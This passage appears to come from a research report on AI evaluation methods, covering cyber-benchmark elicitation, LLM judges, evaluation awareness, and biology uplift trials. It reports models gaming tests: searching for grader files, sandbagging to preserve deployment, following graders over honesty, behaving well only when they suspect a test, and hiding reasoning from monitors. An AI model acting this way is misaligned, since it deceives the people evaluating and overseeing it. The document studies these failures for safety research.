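The other strand tested hacking. The UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models, E and F, on 79 tasks from a benchmark called Intercode and 40 harder ones from Cybench. In each task, the agent had to find a string of text hidden in a computer system. The three institutes began with the same settings, including ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. Each then varied different settings. Seah and colleagues report these effects:

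| Change | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reasoning instructions (Intercode) | success fell from 67.5% to 62.0% | success fell from 56.5% to 55.6% |
| Step-by-step instructions with one example (Intercode) | success fell from 67.5% to 62.8% | success fell from 56.5% to 50.8% |
| Temperature raised from 0.55 to 1.15 (Intercode) | score fell by about 39% | little effect |
| Python tool disabled (Intercode) | token use rose about 13-fold | token use rose about 120-fold |
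| Token limit doubled to 5 million (Cybench) | almost no gain | no data |

When the institutes fitted one statistical model to all the runs, the choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. Of the settings, only temperature had a clear effect, and only for Model E. Seah and colleagues call this somewhat unexpected. Ordinary differences in prompting moved the scores by only a few points, which is mildly encouraging for reliability. But this is weak evidence that elicitation hardly matters, because the institutes compared only a few prompts and did not train the models further. Disabling the Python tool also did not remove access to Python, which remained installed and which the agents learned to run from the command line.

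Only Model E deteriorated in the temperature test, probably because Model F's configuration excluded unlikely words at every temperature and Model E's did not. A short report might omit this setting, and a reader who knew only the temperatures might conclude that the models differed in some deeper way.

Doubling Model E's token budget barely helped on Cybench, even though the model had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts. In 55% of the runs analysed, it restated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next. Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed runs, usually long before the token limit. The network's guidance cites work by the UK institute in which larger budgets raised success rates on cyber tasks, so the limited benefit seen here may be specific to these models.

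Repeated attempts mattered more. On Intercode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model E did so on 39, so a single attempt at each task would have given unstable results. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. The reported score also depends on how the tester combines the attempts. If a model succeeds on 20% of independent attempts at a task, its average score is 20%, but it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A report that didn't specify which figure it used would be almost impossible to interpret.

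Faults in the tests caused some failures. One Intercode prompt named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task required a download that the test environment blocked, and both models failed it every time. A search for typical error messages found signs of such problems in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The scores may therefore understate what E and F can do, although a stronger model might have found a way around these problems.

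Repeating a test doesn't necessarily reveal errors like these. Every institute that downloads the benchmark also downloads the wrong filename, so their results can agree even though all of them are too low. The three institutes had also aligned their set-ups before they began. In a stricter check of reproducibility, each institute would build the test independently from a written description, and the institutes would then compare scores.

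### How often automated graders agree with people

Testers increasingly use another language model, known as a judge, to decide whether an agent behaved safely, because a program can't score this as easily as it can check whether an agent found a hidden string. In the fraud and leakage strand, human graders and two judge models assessed the same runs. The main grading sheet left out the judge models' verdicts so that they wouldn't influence the human graders.

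The exercise measured agreement by the discrepancy rate, which is the share of runs where a judge and the human disagreed on pass or fail. Across the nine languages, the rate ranged from 15% to 36% for Model C, a large commercial model, and from 23% to 41% for Model D, a smaller open one. The judges performed worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

These rates are worse than they may look. Humans passed only about 35% of all runs, so a judge that failed every run without reading it would have disagreed with them about 35% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, allows for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

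κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If a judge and a human each passed 35% of runs at random, they would agree 54.5% of the time. At that pass rate, a discrepancy rate of 15% would give a kappa of about 0.67, 36% would give 0.21, and 41% would give 0.10, where zero means agreement no better than chance. The real values depend on how many runs each judge passed in each language.

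The judges were usually too lenient, although in Mandarin Chinese both were stricter than people. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal account, and the judges classified the request as harmless. In other tasks, an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. Humans counted this as partial compliance, while some judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished. People also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, so some discrepancies reflect an unclear standard rather than a bad judge.

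Poor grading can make other results hard to explain. South Korea's institute used the two judges to score models of different sizes. Larger models generally behaved more safely, but in one family the larger model did worse on fraud. Seah and colleagues could not tell whether that model was less safe or the judges had mislabelled its runs.

The network recommends checking judges against people on a representative sample, and mentions a technique called prediction-powered inference. Suppose a judge grades 1,000 runs and passes 50%. People regrade a random 100 of them, failing 16 that the judge passed and passing 4 that it failed. The judge's pass rate is therefore 12 percentage points too high, and the corrected rate is 38%. The standard error is about 4.6 points, hardly better than the 4.9 from the 100 human grades alone. If the judge had made only four errors in the sample, all of them passing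 runs that people failed, the standard error would be about 2.5 points. An unreliable judge therefore saves very little human work, however many runs it grades.

### How much elicitation is enough

No tester can try every set-up, so someone has to decide when to stop. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, addresses this in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). The Forum considers an assessment valid if its tests accurately measure the intended capabilities and give reliable evidence about risk. This requires proper elicitation, consistent testing across models, suitable baselines, and an analysis that allows for statistical error and context.

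The Forum describes three common ways to show that a model's risk is low. A developer can compare the model with an earlier one already judged safe, which assumes that the benchmarks used for the comparison track the risk. It can test the model for a bottleneck skill, one that an attack would fail without. This works only if experts have identified the right skill, and even then an attacker might combine two models that each fail the test alone. Or it can simulate a large part of an attack, which is the most direct method but takes the most resources.

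For bottleneck tests, the Forum recommends matching elicitation to what realistic adversaries could achieve with their resources. Developers should test versions that seldom refuse, because even attackers with few resources can often get around refusals. They should also leave a margin for better elicitation techniques, or treat a result as valid for a limited time. Testers should distinguish between failures that are easy to fix, limits that some attackers could overcome, and real barriers. The wrong filename in Intercode was easy to fix. Model E's repetition is harder to classify, because better scaffolding might have stopped it, or the model might have been unable to find a better approach.

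The Forum's advice is sensible, but it summarises industry practice without testing it. Its members also have an interest in how strong attackers are assumed to be, since a developer that assumes weak attackers can stop eliciting capabilities sooner and is more likely to get a reassuring result.

Heavy elicitation can also mislead by overstating what an attacker could do. If specialists spend weeks on scaffolding, remove the model's refusals and allow ten attempts at each task, their score may be far higher than a novice would achieve with an ordinary chatbot. In the terms used above, they have measured *C* for the wrong *S*. The Forum notes that even realistic simulations remove obstacles that a criminal would face, because the organisers supply a clear goal, a laboratory and materials. As a partial remedy, the UK institute suggests that if the concern is an inexperienced attacker, testers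 can take their prompts from recorded conversations between such people and AI systems.

This objection is strongest for novices in the first weeks after a release. It weakens once a skilled user publishes a good method that others can copy, and the Forum itself warns that elicitation techniques often improve rapidly after release. It is also weaker for hacking, where repeated attempts take few resources, than for laboratory work, where each attempt takes time and materials. It carries little weight for a well-funded group with its own specialists.

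The objection is compatible with the Singapore Consensus, because the same test can underestimate the worst case and overestimate the typical one. A developer could report two scores, one from a set-up that ordinary users would have and one from the strongest set-up the testers could build. A large gap between them would mean the reassuring conclusion holds only if attackers remain unskilled.

### What another tester needs to know

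Members of the network met in San Diego in December 2025, and the AI Security Institute summarised the results in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agreed that evaluators should set their objectives in advance, choose elicitation to fit those objectives, check transcripts for problems, report uncertainty, and describe each evaluation clearly enough for others to repeat it. They left open whether every evaluation needs a risk model, how to test whole AI systems, and how much information evaluators should share.

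In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the government department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recommends that evaluators publish as much as possible by default. A report should give the purpose of the test, the tasks and scoring rule, the tested model's version and settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. If a model graded the answers, the report should also give that model's version and prompt, and explain how far people checked its grading.

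Under the network's guidance, testers should also record the exact code version, whether safeguards were on, and which elicitation methods they tried and discarded. They should name the company that hosted the model, because hosts can serve compressed or otherwise altered versions of the same model with different capabilities. Full logs should cover both the tested model and the judge.

A second run of a test won't match the first exactly. Outputs can vary even at a temperature of zero, for instance because of how the host groups requests. The two results only need to be compatible. The Canadian department gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for which the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. A second tester who wrote 100 similar questions and got 77% would not have contradicted the first.

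When a test covers a dangerous subject, evaluators have to withhold some of the information that a second tester would need to repeat it. A test of weapons knowledge may contain correct answers about making weapons, and a full account of a successful attack on a model's safeguards would show readers how to repeat the attack. The department recommends giving such material only to vetted recipients with a legitimate need, such as government institutes or the model's developer. The public would get a description of how the evaluators built and validated the test, perhaps with invented examples.

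Evaluators also keep harmless questions secret to keep them out of models' training data. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* proposes publishing some items and hiding the rest. The Canadian department thinks the hidden share must be large, because developers can use the published items to generate similar training data.

If a test is secret and only a description of it is public, outsiders can criticise its design but can't rerun it or inspect its items. Anyone can find the wrong filename in Intercode because the tasks are public. In a secret test of weapons knowledge, a similar mistake could make a dangerous model look safe until someone with access noticed it.

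## Experiments on whether models act differently when tested

Keeping test items secret stops a model from memorising the answers, but the model may still recognise that it is being tested. Recognising or even suspecting this is called evaluation awareness. It threatens propensity tests more than most capability tests, because a model that recognises a test of honesty can behave honestly just for that test, whereas it would still have to solve the problems in a mathematics test it recognised.

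Many propensity tests are honeypots, invented situations that give a model an apparent chance to misbehave unobserved. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review on LessWrong, describes METR's assessment of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR answered "Uncertain" when asked whether it agreed that the model could not be hiding misaligned goals. METR also noted that honeypots reveal less when a model can recognise them as artificial.

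Awareness of being tested sometimes distorts capability scores too. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on work at the testing organisation Apollo Research, Hobbhahn (2025) describes models that searched for files with names like "grader.py" during tests. A model that finds the scoring program may pass without having the skill being tested.

### When awareness biases a result

A model may be able to tell tests from real use, may mention tests in its written reasoning, and may behave differently because it recognizes a test. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others, and a short calculation shows how the three are related.

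Let *t* be the share of test runs in which the model takes itself to be under test, and *d* the share of real uses in which it wrongly does so. Let *w* be its rate of harmful behaviour when it thinks it is under test, and *u* the rate when it doesn't. If tests and real use are otherwise alike, the test understates the real rate of harm by

(*t* − *d*) × (*u* − *w*).

With invented values of *t* = 96%, *d* = 10%, *w* = 0.1% and *u* = 5%, the test would show harmful behaviour in about 0.3% of runs, while the real rate would be 4.5%, fifteen times as high. If either bracket is zero, the test is accurate, so a model that suspects a test everywhere, including in real use, doesn't distort the result, and neither does one that spots every test but behaves the same anyway. If *w* is larger than *u*, the test makes the model look worse than it is.

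### Whether models can tell tests from real use

Measuring *t* − *d* requires showing a model both tests and real use, because a model that classified every conversation as a test would be correct on every test without distinguishing tests from real use.

One approach uses probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a concept from a model's internal activity. *Can you catch an AI that knows it's being watched* describes a 2025 experiment with probes on 15 models, ranging from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Larger models were better at recognising evaluations, and the improvement followed a regular curve. However, a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the model, not that it affects the model's behaviour.

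According to Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026), Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, found that several commercial Chinese models could detect safety tests. The laboratory gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for evaluation awareness. In December 2026, OpenAI said that its newer models could often tell when they were being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The summary gives no rate, but it identifies a likely clue in the inconsistent responses or data that simulated tools sometimes return.

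### What models write about being tested

Most published figures for how often models mention being tested come from their written reasoning, the text that a model produces before it answers. Such remarks were already conspicuous in 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening" (Fortune, 2025).

Apollo Research also tracked such remarks across successive versions of a model related to OpenAI's o3 during reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewards some outputs over others. The share of runs in which the model explicitly identified an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, according to *你的AI在干活还是在刷分？* (钟, 2026), a Chinese news report on the work. An alignment test checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. These versions had received no safety training, so safety training can't explain the rise.

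By late 2026 the rates were much higher. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported a test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure is an estimate of *t* alone. Considering a possibility is also weaker than believing it, and a careful model might consider it during real work too.

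The 96% figure also makes it hard to estimate the effect of awareness by comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. In 200 runs, the model would fail to mention a test in only eight. If it behaved well in all eight, its true rate of bad behaviour in such runs could still be as high as 31%.

Anthropic reported in November that internal evidence connected Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts from an automated behavioural audit. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) explains the method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge then gives a score from 1 to 10. Transcripts that score 6 or more count towards these percentages.

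Cheema rightly objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A judge's view that awareness shaped a choice is an interpretation of one run. Measuring the effect requires running the same scenario with the awareness removed.

Counts of written remarks can also change for reasons unrelated to awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's findings, reports that such remarks were about 30% more common in Claude Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them. Counts can also miss awareness when a model recognises a test but doesn't mention it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no stated awareness in most of the open models it surveyed, and Anthropic has acknowledged that awareness in Mythos 5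 was "not always verbalized".

Models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to whether they recognise tests. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the AI Security Institute's results, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning on instruction, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less when told that a monitor was watching. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect the reasoning of more capable OpenAI models to become harder to monitor. If future models mention being tested less often, they could therefore be recognising fewer tests or merely writing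 less about them.

### Whether behaviour changes

The simplest experiment adds a sentence to the prompt and changes nothing else. Peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this in a honeypot where models could take a forbidden shortcut. The added sentence was "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." With it, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%.

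Peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and this comparison used a single honeypot. A further check supports the same conclusion, though. Across a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, against about 30% for Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, so its low cheating rate on honeypots may be partly due to how recognisable they are.

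OpenAI obtained an apparently contrary result. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. It compared success rates in safety tests with those on similar decisions in real use, and all six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success rate. Telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation shifted the rate substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted the rate in the opposite direction.

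Test designers may choose harder decisions than agents usually face, which weakens the comparison with real use. The experiment with stated purposes avoids this problem because the tasks stayed the same. It may also explain why Peralice saw such a large effect, since the sentence that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour said that the test measured behaviour, which comes close to stating the purpose.

Evidence from an open model, Qwen3-32B, fits this explanation. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* sorted the remarks the model made about tests in its reasoning. Some suggested that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and others that the user was testing its limits. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often after the first kind, so counting both kinds as "awareness" would average two opposite tendencies.

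The largest effect comes from Apollo Research and OpenAI's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, as described in 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026). The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the company's leaders valued honesty but the grader rewarded finishing the task, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise not to do something the task required. A late training version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, compared with 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

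The leaders' supposed wishes were also reversed, so the model was following the grader against the leaders in both cases. 钟 adds a control on a harmless matter, the model's coding style. The model's sensitivity to the grader's preferences grew during training, but when the conflict was between a user and the developer, with no grader involved, the difference stayed near zero. The 87% and 9% figures show that a model can pass an honesty test because it has worked out that honesty scores well, but they don't describe the released o3, which had safety training.

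### The reply that awareness need not change conduct

People don't always behave differently when they know they are being observed, and a model might not either. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude may point out a suspected test but should behave consistently, as though the consequences might be real. Cheema calls this consistency evaluation invariance. On this view, developers should train models to act well whether or not they believe they are being tested, instead of trying to hide the tests from them. Hsu and Arnesen found that a bare statement about evaluation had no significant effect, which gives some support to the idea that models can behave consistently.

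The reply is sound in principle, but developers can't assume that it holds for a particular model. In Peralice's experiment, it roughly held for Fable 5.1 but failed for its successor, Fable 5.2. The same uncertainty affects claims of progress. After a security incident in which Mythos 5 attacked real people during a test, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagreed about why newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives two possible explanations, improved training and the models' awareness that they were being tested.

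Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, reports that training meant to stop models from scheming cut covert actions by o3 from 13% to 0.4%, while its stated awareness of being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. That rise is too small to explain the drop in covert actions if o3 always mentions when it suspects a test. But if o3 often leaves such suspicions out of its reasoning, the figures can't rule out that it behaved better because it suspected it was being tested.

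Bad behaviour remains informative even when a model suspects a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation behind the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure. A model that attacks whenever it can convince itself that its targets are simulated is dangerous if it is too easily convinced.

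To determine whether a given model acts differently because it thinks it is being tested, researchers would need to compare the same decisions in real use and in tests. They could rebuild a sample of real episodes as tests, each from the same starting point, and have graders score both versions without knowing which was which. They could also randomly vary what the model believes about the purpose of the rebuilt episodes. The first comparison would measure the difference in behavior between real use and tests, and the second would show whether beliefs about testing cause it. Hsu and Arnesen made a version of both comparisons, although their real and test decisions were similar rather than identical.

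Such a study is feasible for common faults. If a model misbehaves about 2% of the time, about 1,500 independent runs of each kind would estimate the gap to within one percentage point. For an act that occurs once in 100,000 runs, even a rough comparison would need several hundred thousand runs of each kind. The average can also hide differences within real use. A contributor to the discussion of *Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* points out that a model might behave well in real use only where it expects monitoring. Researchers would therefore have to separately examine cases where it has reason to think that nobody is looking, such as work for a customer whose data the company does not keep.

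### Making tests more realistic

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* groups the remedies into making tests resemble real use, limiting what models learn about evaluations in training, and suppressing awareness. The evidence on training is discouraging so far. In a small training run described by Hobbhahn, researchers first removed the examples that showed evaluation awareness, but the awareness still rose during training.

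Evaluators make tests more realistic to bring *t* down to *d*. Whether this works seems to depend more on particular details than on overall polish. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended on whether the task was plausible, and much less on how realistic the scenario was. Realistic emails in a simulated office, for example, won't help much if no employer would give the agent its assignment. Removing instructions that told models to reflect on their own thinking also eliminated awareness, even in capable models. Ivanov, who designed a set of scheming tests called LURE, reports making them indistinguishable from data on real use. He adds that it would be acceptable for a model to expect evaluation all the time, as long as it couldn't tell which situations were tests.

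That result covers only the models and detection methods that Ivanov tried, and a later model may notice something that those models missed. A realistic test also doesn't necessarily show how a model will behave in use. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* gives the example of a model that believes it is really designing a company's security system. Its behaviour may still be a poor guide to how it will act in its eventual cybersecurity job if that job is different.

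Developers can build tests from real conversations instead of inventing situations. OpenAI's method in *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* takes conversations from a recent model's real use, removes identifying details, keeps the beginning of each one fixed, and lets the new model continue. The tests therefore keep the variety and untidiness of real requests. Longterm Wiki reports that OpenAI found "far lower" rates of models being aware of testing in tests built from real use than in its usual pre-release tests.

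A low rate of stated awareness is encouraging, but it doesn't directly measure the gap in behaviour. The recorded conversations also come from users of an older model. A more capable model may attract different users and requests, and an agent's tools have to be simulated once its actions depart from the recorded ones. Rare events are the hardest to test this way. If a dangerous opportunity arises once in a million conversations, a replay of 100,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. Tests built from real use therefore can't fully replace honeypots, which are designed to supply those opportunities.

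### Changing the internal representation of a test

Researchers can also try to make a model act as though it were not under test. In a technique called steering, they find a pattern of internal activity associated with being tested, then weaken or strengthen it while the model runs. According to Longterm Wiki, weakening one such pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut the model's stated awareness of being tested from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. Hobbhahn likewise reports that removing awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it.

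These experiments come closest to showing that awareness itself causes good behaviour, because the scenario doesn't change. But steering may alter more than one belief. One pattern that grew stronger during Sonnet 4.5's training was for "fake or suspicious content". Weakening a pattern like that might make a model less cautious about suspicious requests in general, so it would behave worse even if awareness of being tested had no effect on its behaviour. Researchers can check for general damage by steering equally hard in unrelated directions, but that check wouldn't separate suspicion of a test from suspicion of a user.

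*Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* steered several open reasoning models towards and away from test awareness, and found significant effects on safety that differed between models. A developer therefore can't apply a correction from one model to another. In the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, the model still stated awareness of being tested in up to 40% of runs after steering, so the measured misbehaviour rates may underestimate those of a model that doesn't suspect a test at all.

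### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a capability test could do badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted, but found no evidence yet that they tried to do so spontaneously. Apollo Research's later tests of Meta's Muse Spark make that finding less reassuring. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that the model showed the highest rate of stated awareness of being tested that Apollo had seen, named Apollo and METR in its reasoning, and underperformed to preserve its deployment.

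Muse Spark's written reasoning revealed its behavior. A model that didn't write out such reasoning would be much harder to catch, and a low score alone can't show whether a model lacks a skill or is withholding it. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute published an exercise that compared ten methods for telling the two apart. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

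Sandbagging undermines the use of capability tests to rule out risks. A model's failure on a test is evidence of safety only if the testers also have reason to think the model tried. Such reasons include a similar score after further training on the task, or similar failures in real work where success would have helped the user.

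## Trials with human participants

Even when a model performs as well as it can on a test, the score doesn't measure what a person could do with its advice. Uplift studies test this, typically by randomly assigning people with similar backgrounds to do the same task with or without an AI model. These studies estimate how much AI raises *b*, the term in the formula for expected harm that represents the chance of solving the technical problems.

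Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or more motivated than those who don't. The control group normally keeps ordinary internet access, so that information anyone could find through a search engine isn't counted as a benefit of AI. For dangerous subjects, participants do harmless substitute tasks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term, because the word presupposes that AI helps.

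### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. Of the participants, 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

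The tasks modelled reverse genetics, in which a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and making cells produce a virus. The virus was harmless, and the tasks used unrelated materials so that they could not be combined into a usable whole. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered success at all three core tasks as the main outcome. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for the individual tasks.

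| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed all the core tasks. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

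AI came closest to showing a clear benefit in cell culture, where participants using it succeeded more often and about six days sooner. If AI made no difference, a gap in success rates at least this large in AI's favour would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (80% with AI against 63% without) and statistically significant. But excluding people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable, and one significant result is weaker evidence when several tasks are compared.

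The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, but these results are not independent, because anyone who fails an early step also misses the later ones. After seeing the data, they fitted a statistical model to all five tasks combined and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because there were so few successes, the estimate relies on the assumption that AI's effects on different tasks are related. Most of the successes came from pipetting and cell culture, so the estimate is less informative about the harder tasks.

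### How many participants a trial needs

The power of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have given the trial 90% power to detect that difference. The actual rates were near 6%, so the same number of people gave the trial far less power.

For a standard two-sided test at the 5% significance level, 80% power requires a group size of

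*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true success rates without and with AI, and *p̄* is their average. If 5% of controls succeed and AI doubles this to 10%, *n* is about 435 people per group. Active Site used a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, and even that would need about 340. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, from 6.6% to about 12%. It would have missed such an effect nearly two times in three.

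A trial can therefore find "no significant effect" even when the true effect is serious. Suppose 40 groups a year attempted a dangerous project at which 5% would succeed without AI. Doubling the success rate would mean four successes a year instead of two, and an increase at the top of Active Site's interval would mean about five. The trial can't rule out either increase. It does make very large effects, such as a fivefold rise, unlikely, which surprised many of the experts who had forecast its results.

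Assessors who want reassurance need a different sample-size calculation, because the trial has to rule out an unacceptable effect. If AI has no effect and 5% of both groups succeed, about 620 people per group would give an 80% chance that the 95% interval excludes a doubling of the success rate. The number depends on how much uplift is unacceptable, and there is no consensus on that, as Hong and colleagues note. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues list uplift studies paired with practical thresholds among the research priorities for biological security.

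Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need by measuring something that happens more often. Detecting a rise from 25% to 50% takes only about 58 people per group, which makes intermediate steps attractive outcomes. But researchers must then make a longer inference, from growing cells successfully to producing a virus.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot with five people in each group and rejects formal hypothesis tests for uplift studies. It argues that these studies should instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do, since regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Such descriptions help explain why people fail, but many safety frameworks require a yes-or-no decision at a threshold. A developer can't make that decision from a description of ten people without an estimate of the effect's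 size.

### Novices at a computer and at a bench

Models of the same generation looked far more helpful on tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.5-fold. The headline figure of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio. On the virology troubleshooting test on which o3 had beaten 94% of experts, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without, while experts without AI scored 22%.

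This trial was less strict than Active Site's. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI instead of being assigned at random, some had experience testing models, and a few found some of the questions online. The effect is probably too large for these faults to explain fully. On a long virology design task, however, AI users did no better than the controls (53% against 58%). Both groups had received the key scientific paper for that task, so part of AI's advantage on other tasks may have come from finding the right source.

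The results from models and people therefore diverge as the task gets closer to real work. A model alone beats most experts at written troubleshooting. Novices with a model answer about 3.5 times as many questions correctly as controls, but in a laboratory their gain is uncertain, perhaps 1.4-fold. These ratios aren't strictly comparable, because the tasks and the controls' success rates differ. Similarly, a model that can spot errors planted in a published laboratory protocol may still be unable to help someone whose experiment has failed (Batalis, 2026, *What Did We Actually Measure?*).

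The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) infers that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. A common explanation is that physical work relies on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Consistent with this explanation, participants in both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model.

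*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the conversations and notebooks from the DNA assembly task, suggests that bad advice also played a large part. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a library of 17, which they could do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original trial counted 56 as having chosen correctly. But many had ordered extra pieces, and according to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four used an unsuitable assembly method.

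Of the 29 people left who could have succeeded, 12 did. The success rate at the hands-on step may therefore be as high as 41%, not the 21% the original count implied. The figure for all novices could be lower, since people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, the finding makes the trial less reassuring about later models, because better models could correct wrong advice much more easily than they could make up for poor manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions.

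### Programmers with and without AI

Researchers can run similar trials in software, where they can study the real work instead of a harmless substitute. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers supplied 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each one. Because every programmer did some tasks with AI and some without, differences in skill affected the results less than they would have if each programmer had been assigned to only one condition.

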